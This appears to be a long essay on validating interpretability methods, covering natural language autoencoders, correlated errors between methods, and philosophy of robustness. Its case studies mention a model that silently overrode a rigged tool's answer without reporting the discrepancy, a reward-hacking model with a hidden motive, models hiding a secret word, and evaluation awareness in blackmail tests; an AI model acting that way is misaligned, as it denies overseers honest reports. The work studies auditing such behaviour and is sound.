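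To test whether the reconstructor favours true claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and among false claims, deleting one related to the topic did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that this ordering would be expected if the score rewards closeness to the topic, since true claims about a text also tend to be the closest to its topic.

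Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how finely the reconstructor in one released autoencoder distinguishes between descriptions. An activation's own description fitted it better than the description of an activation from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. The original description fitted better than a fluent version with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this could be chance. The test also assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful because these descriptions contain many false claims.

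A private code between the two copies doesn't seem to be the problem. Denamganaï had another model reword the descriptions, and this barely changed the reconstructed vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small losses even after translating the text into French.

### The false statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions made many false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. In Zhang and Turner's summary of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore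 advise users to read the descriptions for recurring themes and not to rely on single statements.

They also found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained the method on three open models and found that the rate rose. Reconstruction correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combined unsupported claims and writing faults. These correlations are less informative than they look, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

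Lek and colleagues also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. One description gave a performer several invented names, none of them the one in the text. Yet the descriptions still carried a lot of information. Another language model, given only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues made false and unsupported claims less common with a training reward that depends on the whole range of activations a description fits, but at least 60% of claims still lacked support.

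All these measurements concern claims that anyone can check by reading the source text. Claims about what the model plans or believes are more interesting for safety, but there is no text to check them against, and their accuracy might be higher or lower.

### Corroboration by other methods

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check their main findings in other ways. The checks differ a good deal in what they establish.

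An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and then found such examples. People can confirm these examples by reading them, without trusting any interpretability method. Proving that the examples caused the behaviour would require retraining the model without them.

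**Edited descriptions.** When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added a multiple of the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no such effect on this model.

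The edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", so the researchers designed a second experiment to avoid this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave one even when the user asked for an odd number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. The resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public service.

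Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but point out that the vector might act as an added instruction rather than reveal a belief the model already had. The steering vector also depends only on the two texts, so it might work even if the original description was wrong about the activation. Success shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model. To test the verbalizer as well, researchers could apply the same vector where the descriptions mention no reward or rhyme and check whether it works less well.

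**Manipulated prompts.** The descriptions sometimes suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned being evaluated. This happened in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

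These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On a blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant passage.

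The researchers also gave the autoencoder to an agent investigating a model whose underlying motive was already known, the reward-hacking model from the auditing game by Marks and colleagues. According to Anthropic, agents with the autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

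This is a stronger check than any comparison with another method, because the trainers knew the motive. But the setup was favourable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for the motive. When they trained autoencoders on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive that explained them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

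Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), working outside Anthropic, also report encouraging results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They gave a verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and for most of the models the text revealed the word. This again tests the method against a known answer, but Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually readable traces in such differences.

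### The chain of trust behind one finding

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that stored answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect a particular output. The graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool returned anything. It also showed that the model attended to both answers when it wrote its reply, but more strongly to its own answer. The table traces this finding back through the methods it depends on.

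| What needs support | What supports it | What this support takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The description of a stored answer | The reconstructor can recover much of the activation from the text | Text that identifies an activation also describes it correctly |
| The same description | An attribution graph shows a similar route | The features have the right labels, and gradients estimate their effects well |
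| Attribution graphs | Changing a feature changes the model's output as the graph predicts | The features correspond to something in the original model |
| Interventions on features | Tests on planted mechanisms and comparisons of different interventions | The test networks resemble Claude, and the interventions don't cause misleading behaviour |

The first row adds almost nothing, so most of the support for the stored answer comes from the graph. Attribution graphs give a quicker estimate of what an intervention would do, just as attribution patching gives a quicker estimate of what activation patching would do.

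Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention of the kind in the third row. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their attribution graph included a feature for Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, but the answer came from Claude itself, so a badly wrong substitute would probably have led to false predictions. The result supports attribution graphs in general, but doesn't confirm the particular graph for the rigged tool.

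Several links also share a possible source of error because they rely on Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions for the warm start, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether claims were true, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the audits. If these models tend to favour the same plausible but false explanations of how a language model thinks, such an explanation could appear in the descriptions and then pass the grading. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions for signs of test awareness and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This confirms that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't test whether they were true.

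Validation can even be circular. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite as evidence for their method that its descriptions generally agree with sparse autoencoder features, whose labels usually come from language models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, use Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method to write and score labels for sparse autoencoder features. They stress that their trials were informal and ask other researchers for benchmarks that are hard to game. If researchers used each method to validate the other, agreement between the methods could reflect a shared mistake about what a feature represents.

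Outside facts can break such a circle, as the mistranslated training examples did for the language switching. Šekrst and Geld observe that such facts are hardest to find where the method is most needed. When a model has developed a hidden aim that nobody planted, there may be no training document to find and no trainer who knows the answer, so an auditor may have to rely on only the descriptions and other interpretability methods.

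## When agreement between fallible methods counts as evidence

Two fallible methods can together provide strong evidence if they seldom produce the same error. If a probe and an ablation experiment both indicate that a feature is real, we need to know how often both would do so if the feature weren't real.

### Two positive results

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate features, of which 200 are real, meaning that the network represents them. Before any test, each candidate has a 0.2 probability of being real. She has two methods, A and B, each of which detects a real feature with probability 0.8 and wrongly flags any other candidate with probability 0.2.

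Method A gives a positive result for 160 of the 200 real features and for 160 of the 800 others, so half of its positive results are right:

P(real | A positive) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

She then applies method B to these 320 candidates. Suppose the two methods' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a candidate is real, A's result tells us nothing more about B's. B then gives a positive result for 80% of the 160 real features, which is 128, and for 20% of the 160 false ones, which is 32:

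P(real | both positive) = (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.128 / 0.16 = 0.8

Now suppose that B has an 80% chance of raising a false alarm wherever A has raised one, while their detections of real features remain independent. B still confirms 128 real features, but it also confirms 128 of the 160 false ones:

P(real | both positive) = (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.128 / 0.256 = 0.5

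B's result is now useless for checking A's positive results. Even a negative result wouldn't help, because B rejects 32 of the real features and 32 of the false ones.

Testing each method separately can't reveal this problem. If B raises false alarms on 128 of the 160 unreal candidates that A wrongly accepted, and on only 32 (5%) of the 640 that A correctly rejected, its overall false-alarm rate is still 20% (160 out of 800). Both methods would therefore look exactly as good as they did when their errors were independent.

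If c is the probability that B repeats a false alarm from A, the probability that a feature is real when both methods give a positive result is 0.8 / (0.8 + c). At c = 0.4, this is 0.67. At c = 1, it is 0.44, lower than the 0.5 from A alone, because B then confirms every false alarm but only 80% of the real features.

Two methods can also miss the same features, which matters to an auditor who finds no sign of a hidden aim. If their errors are independent, both methods miss only 8 of the 200 real features, and a candidate that both reject has a 1.5% chance of being real. If B misses 80% of the real features that A misses, they both miss 32, and the chance rises to 5.9%.

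### Why interpretability methods may err together

Methods that look very different can still share a source of error. The table lists some ways this could happen in interpretability, based on problems from earlier tests.

| What the methods share | How they could make the same mistake | What a researcher could change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Even an untrained network's activations carry information about the words, so a probe and a sparse autoencoder may both find "sentiment" there | Run both methods on copies with random weights |
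| Prompts | If harmful and harmless prompts differ in phrasing, both methods may detect the phrasing | Use prompts that separate phrasing from harm |
| Ablation values | If the replacement prompt has the same token positions, patching can't show that positions matter, whether it is used to find the circuit or to score it | Use several kinds of replacement |
| Dictionary | An attribution graph and a steering experiment built on one sparse autoencoder both lack any feature it missed | Train another dictionary, or test the activations directly |
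| Labelling model | A language model that writes every label may give the same plausible but false description to the outputs of both methods | Use human labels or an unrelated model |

Errors can also coincide because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the unreal candidates are easy and never cause a false alarm, while each method has a 40% chance of a false alarm on each hard one. Each method's overall false-alarm rate is still 20%. But if A gives a false alarm, the candidate must be hard, so B also has a 40% chance of giving one. After two positive results, the probability that the candidate is real is then 0.67 instead of 0.8, even if the methods have nothing in common.

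A researcher can estimate how often two methods raise false alarms together by running both on cases known to lack the feature. If each method raises a false alarm on 20 of 100 such cases, and their errors are independent, both should do so on about 4. If both do so on 16, the second method's agreement adds very little evidence on cases of that kind. The estimate applies to a language model only if the same things tend to cause false alarms in the model as in the test cases.

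### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

Doctors often have to assess a new test when no perfect test exists to compare it with. Walter and Irwig point out that treating one method, such as a senior clinician's diagnosis, as free of errors biases the estimated error rates of the others. In the example with independent errors, a researcher who took A's results as the truth would see B confirm 160 of A's 320 positives. She would conclude that B detects 50% of real features, when it detects 80%.

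*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can sometimes estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who has the disease. They give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease. There are six unknowns: each test's false-positive rate (α₁ and α₂), each test's false-negative rate (β₁ and β₂), and the share of each population that has the disease (θ₁ and θ₂).

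Each person gets one of four combinations of results. The four frequencies in a population add up to 1, so only three are independent, and two populations provide six. For a population in which a share θ has the disease, the equations are

P(+, +) = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

P(+, −) = θ(1 − β₁)β₂ + (1 − θ)α₁(1 − α₂)

P(−, +) = θβ₁(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)(1 − α₁)α₂

With two tests, one population isn't enough, because it gives three frequencies for five unknowns. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own value of θ. Three tests need only one population, which gives seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

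The method relies on several assumptions:

- The tests' errors are conditionally independent.
- Each test has the same error rates in both populations.
- The disease is more common in one population than in the other.
- At least one test is known to be better than chance. Without this, the equations have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy trade places.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. It uses two populations, one from a school district and the other from a sanatorium.

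| Mantoux result | Tine result | School district (555 people) | Sanatorium (1,322 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 14 | 887 |
| Positive | Negative | 4 | 31 |
| Negative | Positive | 9 | 37 |
| Negative | Negative | 528 | 367 |

They estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had the disease. The estimated false-positive rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and the false-negative rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. They checked the false-negative rates against results for 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis. Mantoux had missed 3.0% of those patients and Tine 3.3%, close to the estimates.

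The check is encouraging, but it covers only false negatives, because all those patients had the disease. They also came from the same study as the sanatorium data. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence is less convincing in their own example of two skin tests, since the same reaction could easily cause errors in both.

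Hui and Walter wrote about medicine, so applying their method to interpretability is only an illustration. Suppose a researcher has two collections of 1,000 candidate features each, with 200 real features in one and 600 in the other. She uses the methods from the earlier example whose false alarms tend to coincide, but assumes that their errors are independent.

| Result | Collection with 200 real features | Collection with 600 real features |
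|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 256 | 448 |
| Only A positive | 64 | 112 |
| Only B positive | 64 | 112 |
| Both negative | 616 | 328 |

Her equations have an exact solution in which both methods detect 80% of real features and never raise a false alarm, and the collections contain 400 and 700 real features. In the first collection, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 400 = 256 features with two positive results. She would conclude that every feature with two positive results is real, although half of those in the first collection are not.

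She couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because the wrong solution fits perfectly. A third collection wouldn't help if the methods behaved the same way on it, because the same incorrect error rates would fit it too. A negative control would expose the mistake. On 1,000 candidates known to be unreal, both methods would give positive results for 160, which would be impossible if they never gave false positives.

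### Robustness

Philosophers of science often call a finding robust if several methods that are at least partly independent lead to it. This idea strongly influences scientific practice. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) notes that reviewers often hold up a paper until it includes a further result that supports the same conclusion.

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a test for robustness in which researchers apply several independent procedures, look for what stays the same across them, identify the conditions under which it does, and explain the cases where it doesn't. Wimsatt takes up the philosopher Charles Peirce's contrast between reasoning that resembles a chain and reasoning that resembles a cable made of many slender fibres.

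If an argument has m steps that must all be right, and each independently has probability p of being wrong, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. With ten steps and a 5% chance of error at each, it fails about 40% of the time. But if n independent arguments support the same conclusion, and each fails with probability q, they all fail with probability q^n. Three arguments that each fail 40% of the time all fail only 6.4% of the time.

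This calculation shows that extra arguments protect a conclusion from losing all its support. It doesn't follow that a researcher should believe anything that at least one of several methods finds. Three independent methods, each with a 20% false-alarm rate, will together flag 49% of the candidates that aren't real features. To guard against false alarms, she has to require the methods to agree, but then she will miss more real features. In the original example, requiring agreement keeps only 128 of the 200 real features.

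Wimsatt describes a case from astronomy in which such a requirement hid something real. Scientists combined several pictures of Mars so that random noise would average out and faint details would appear. The procedure also removed the moon Deimos, because it was in a different place in each picture. They recovered it because they already knew it was there and could adjust the program.

### Coincidence in microscopes and in models

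One of the best-known arguments from agreement concerns dense bodies, small dark spots in blood platelets. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking discusses why biologists believe the spots are real. They appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work by different physical processes. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false spots in the same places.

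His case for trusting microscopes rests on more than agreement. Biologists can inject fluid into a part of a cell they see under the microscope, which resembles an intervention on a network. People can also draw a grid, shrink it until it is too small to see, and check that a microscope shows the grid they drew. This resembles a test on a planted mechanism. Interpretability researchers who compare two methods often have much less evidence about either method than biologists have about microscopes.

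The coincidence argument fails if the methods share an assumption that leads them to the same wrong answer. Wimsatt calls such agreement illusory robustness, and his main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive or multiply. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models had implied that group selection should seldom matter. But when the biologist Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles, it had a strong effect, sometimes enough to overwhelm opposing selection on individuals.

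Wade then found that the models widely shared five assumptions, all unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups.

The models came from different biologists, including some sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish for a particular answer doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt blames a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Interpretability researchers could have similar habits. If teams with different tools all assume that features are directions, their agreement isn't independent evidence for a conclusion that depends on that assumption.

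### The mesosome

Philosophers have argued at length about whether the history of the mesosome undermines arguments from robustness. According to Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, electron microscopists announced the discovery of this bag-shaped membrane structure in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s, and microbiologists withdrew the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In the meantime, researchers proposed functions for it, such as attaching to a bacterium's chromosomes and pulling them apart as the cell grows.

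In 1993, Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness had failed in this case. According to Culp's summary of his argument in *Defending Robustness* (1994), microscopists spent 15 years interpreting pictures of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence for mesosomes, before concluding that the preparation had created the mesosomes. Rasmussen also saw circularity in the research, because scientists judged an experiment partly by whether it gave the result they thought was right.

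Some of the techniques were less independent than they looked. *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (Nanninga, 1968) describes mesosomes in frozen bacteria, and freezing seems very different from chemical fixation. But Nanninga treated some of the bacteria with osmium tetroxide, a common chemical fixative, before freezing them. The close association between the mesosome and the part of the cell containing its DNA was visible in some of these treated specimens, so that observation is poor evidence against the suspicion that the fixative was responsible.

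Culp defended robustness. According to Hudson's *Mesosomes* (1999), she argued that microbiologists had used robust reasoning to reject the mesosome, or at least could have. Hudson disagreed, arguing that they used "reliable process reasoning", meaning they accepted what a procedure showed because they had grounds to think it reliable. He extended his criticism of robustness to other sciences in his 2014 book *Seeing Things*.

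A technique from the end of this period illustrates the kind of grounds Hudson has in mind. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) examined thin slices of frozen bacteria without fixing, staining or drying them, so those steps couldn't create false structures. Cutting damaged the slices severely, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so the researchers could recognise it. They were confident because they knew how the procedure could go wrong and what its errors would look like.

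Hudson is right that this kind of knowledge matters, and defenders of robustness need it too, because they can't tell whether two techniques are independent without knowing something about how each one fails. But agreement itself can still add evidence. In the example with 1,000 candidate features, neither method is reliable enough to establish a feature alone, yet agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 if their errors are independent. Researchers can easily be wrong about that independence, as they were with the mesosome.

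William Bechtel, a philosopher of biology, studied how cell biologists come to accept a new research technique, often before anyone fully understands how it works. He found that they look for three things: definite results that others can repeat, agreement with other techniques, and a fit with a plausible theory of what they are studying. The mesosome did fairly well on all three for a time. Interpretability methods can also do well on them and still be wrong, since software easily produces repeatable results and a language model can write a plausible story about almost any feature.

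### When repeating a test beats varying it

Even when two methods are independent, using both isn't always better than using one of them twice. In a simple version of Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), an instrument is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and gives random answers. Suppose a hypothesis has a 0.2 probability of being true and an unreliable instrument gives a positive result 20% of the time, whatever the truth. The table shows the probability of the hypothesis after two positive results.

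| Chance that each instrument is reliable | Same instrument twice | Two independent instruments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

When the instruments are probably unreliable, two positive results from the same instrument are better evidence than one from each of two instruments. An instrument that gives random results would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable. When the instruments are probably reliable, repetition matters less and a second instrument helps more.

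Repeating a method helps only if its errors vary from one run to the next. A probe with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it reads the same activations, so rerunning it won't show whether it has learned to detect phrasing instead of harm. Repeating a procedure with new random seeds or new data can reveal errors that come from the seed or the sample, but not a bias that affects every run.

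### Convergent and discriminant validity

Agreement is also weak evidence if two methods would agree no matter what they were supposed to measure. Psychologists faced this problem in tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a good test should agree with a different method of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

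They proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero. Their correlation should be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method, and preferably higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar whichever methods are used.

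Few of the studies they examined met all these conditions. In one from 1934, researchers measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, using ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The pupils' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, so a child rated as honest usually got good ratings for the other traits too.

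A 1937 study of rats had a similar problem. Hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as two hunger scores or two thirst scores from the wheel. Hunger scores from the wheel and from another apparatus correlated at 0.48. The wheel scores evidently depended in large part on the apparatus rather than on hunger or thirst.

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because the score reflects both. *The Five Validity Types*, a guide to validating claims about circuits, similarly notes that the phrase "the IOI circuit" (for indirect object identification) conflates a behaviour with the components that one method found. Its criteria include convergent validity, and it also requires comparisons with a baseline. In one case it cites, an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.48 looked impressive, but random vectors scored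 0.44.

Some earlier results in interpretability amount to failures of discriminant validity, in which a method's output agrees with something it should differ from. Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and some interpretability scores are equally high for trained and random networks.

The invented researcher with the harmful-request probe could use Campbell and Fiske's approach to compare it with a sparse autoencoder. She would use each method to score the same prompts for harmfulness and for whether the model is about to refuse. Suppose she got these correlations:

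| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness by probe and harmfulness by autoencoder | 0.50 |
| Refusal by probe and refusal by autoencoder | 0.46 |
| Harmfulness by probe and refusal by autoencoder | 0.49 |
| Refusal by probe and harmfulness by autoencoder | 0.47 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both by probe | 0.85 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both by autoencoder | 0.80 |

The 0.50 in the first row gives her little reason to think that either method has found harmfulness in particular, because her probe's harmfulness scores agree almost as well with the autoencoder's refusal scores. The high figures in the last two rows suggest that each method may be measuring nearly the same thing when it scores harmfulness and refusal.

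On ordinary prompts, the methods' harmfulness scores could agree with their refusal scores because models usually refuse harmful requests. To test whether the methods distinguish the two, a researcher needs prompts that separate them, such as harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. If the methods work, their harmfulness scores should still agree with each other on those prompts, but no longer with their refusal scores.

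The two harmfulness scores might disagree for any of three reasons that Campbell and Fiske suggest: neither method measures harmfulness, only one does, or harmfulness isn't a single property. In the last case, the model might represent violence, fraud and self-harm separately and have no general representation of "harmful". Two sound methods could then disagree because each measured a different part of what the researcher called "harmful".

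## Whether justification needs a foundation

Agreement between a probe and a sparse autoencoder is good evidence only if each does better than guessing and they seldom make the same mistake. A researcher needs reasons to believe both, and these usually come from tests with other methods. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a chain of reasons has to end, and if so, where.

### The regress argument and its classical answers

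Suppose a researcher believes that a certain attention head copies names, and cites a patching experiment as her reason. Asked why she trusts patching, she cites its success on networks with planted circuits. Asked why those networks are a fair test, she cites measurements of how closely they resemble ordinary ones. Her chain of reasons can go on forever, return to a claim it has already used, stop at a claim she has no reason to believe, or stop at one she is justified in believing without support from any other belief. Foundationalists argue that an endless chain, a circle and an arbitrary stop can't justify anything. They conclude that if anyone is justified in believing anything, some beliefs must be justified without support from others.

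Strong foundationalists, most famously Descartes, require these basic beliefs to be certain. However, very little is certain. The researcher may be certain that she seems to see a screen, but it is hard to infer from this that the screen exists, let alone that a claim about attention heads is true.

Modest foundationalists think basic beliefs can be fallible. For them, someone can be justified in believing that a screen shows 0.37 just because she sees it, although people sometimes misread screens. Laurence BonJour raised the main objection in 1985. If she has a reason to think that beliefs of this kind are usually true, that reason is a further belief, which also needs justification, so the regress continues. Without such a reason, stopping there seems arbitrary.

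BonJour defended coherentism at the time, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. Its critics reply that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still have nothing to do with the world, like the plot of a good novel. The earlier example of 1,000 candidate features, of which 200 are real, shows the problem in numbers. Suppose two methods each flag half of the candidates at random:

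P(real | both positive) = (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

The probability is the same as before the tests, and ten more methods of this kind wouldn't change it. Agreement can strengthen evidence only if each method already provides some.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, raise a further difficulty for coherentists. They sort explanation methods by their inventors' assumptions about whether explanations exist independently of people and how anyone could know them. They warn that validating one method against another may be difficult or even meaningless when the inventors' assumptions differ. This seems too pessimistic where both methods make predictions about the same network, since the predictions can be compared whatever the inventors assumed.

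Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable, so the chain of justification can stop at any belief that a reliable process produced. The hardest question for reliabilists is which process to count, because the process behind any belief can be described in many ways. The probes in *False Sense of Security*, for example, did well on familiar collections of requests and badly on unfamiliar ones. A new request might be familiar in topic but not in phrasing. Whether the probe's classification of it comes from a reliable process depends on whether we describe the process as "using a linear probe", "using it on a familiar topic" or "using it on unfamiliar phrasing".

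### What could be certain about a network

Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network exactly, repeat any intervention, and, because the network is a mathematical function, prove theorems about it. This makes interpretability look like an unusually good subject for a foundationalist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researchers to a physicist who knew every fundamental particle and could see and move each atom at will, but they point out that knowing all this about a network doesn't amount to understanding how it works.

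A single neuron shows why. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. A permutation is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. One kind of neuron receives 1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd, and the opposite values for the right permutation. It adds the two numbers and replaces a negative total with zero, so it outputs 2 when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd, and 0 otherwise.

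Anyone can confirm the neuron's outputs by computing them from the weights. But the weights contain only numbers, so a researcher who says that the neuron detects an even permutation paired with an odd one has brought in the concept of evenness herself. A list of five items has only 120 permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs, so she can check her description against every pair.

Even a perfect fit doesn't determine what role the numbers play. She could say that 1 and −1 label the two halves of the set of permutations, or that they are one-by-one matrices, which the network multiplies to compute whether the combined permutation is even. The two descriptions agree on every output of this neuron and differ only in what they suggest about the rest of the network, so describing the neuron more precisely can't decide between them.

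A researcher can't check every input to a language model. If she says that a direction tracks harmful requests, she is generalising from a sample, which could be unrepresentative even if she measured every activation in it exactly. Similarly, an exact result from an intervention shows what happened when she changed one activation in one run, but "this head copies names" is a claim about many other prompts.

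Her claim is also about something outside the network. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a pattern of activations represents something only if it corresponds in the right way to features of the input, and so of the world. Whether a direction represents harm therefore depends partly on which requests are harmful, and nobody can learn that from the weights.

A researcher can be certain of the numbers and still be wrong about the concept, the generalisation or the connection to the world. A proof can remove the uncertainty about generalisation, because a theorem can cover every input.

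### Turning an interpretation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues showed how to use an interpretation to prove that a network performs well in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. According to the interpretation, the head attends mostly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. For example, 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40.

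Each proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that b can't be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b.

Two programs of this kind are trivial. One always returns zero, which is correct but useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes enormous computation and requires no understanding. An interpretation is supposed to allow a program that is much faster than trying every input and still returns a high number. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, recommends this as a test for any causal account of a network, however researchers arrived at it.

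The faster proofs check fewer cases. An attention head produces a weighted average of what it attends to, so on the input (5, 17, 40, 23), a mixture of 5 and 17 can't cause more error than the worse of the two would alone. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this type is right on simplified inputs such as (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23), it must also be right on the original. The program then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Further shortcuts rely on more of the interpretation.

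| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network, and the small effect of word order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, that attention depends mainly on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also, an approximation of the attention pattern by a single "size" direction | 2²² | 67.5% |

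The proof in the second row needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, and loses less than five percentage points. Wherever the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the program uses the worst possible value. This makes the test much stricter than ordinary ablation, which measures only the average damage.

Gross and colleagues also found signs that a more accurate interpretation gives a tighter bound. The "size" direction describes some of the 151 networks better than others, and the proofs that relied on it tended to give higher bounds for the networks it described better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how well the direction described the network accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

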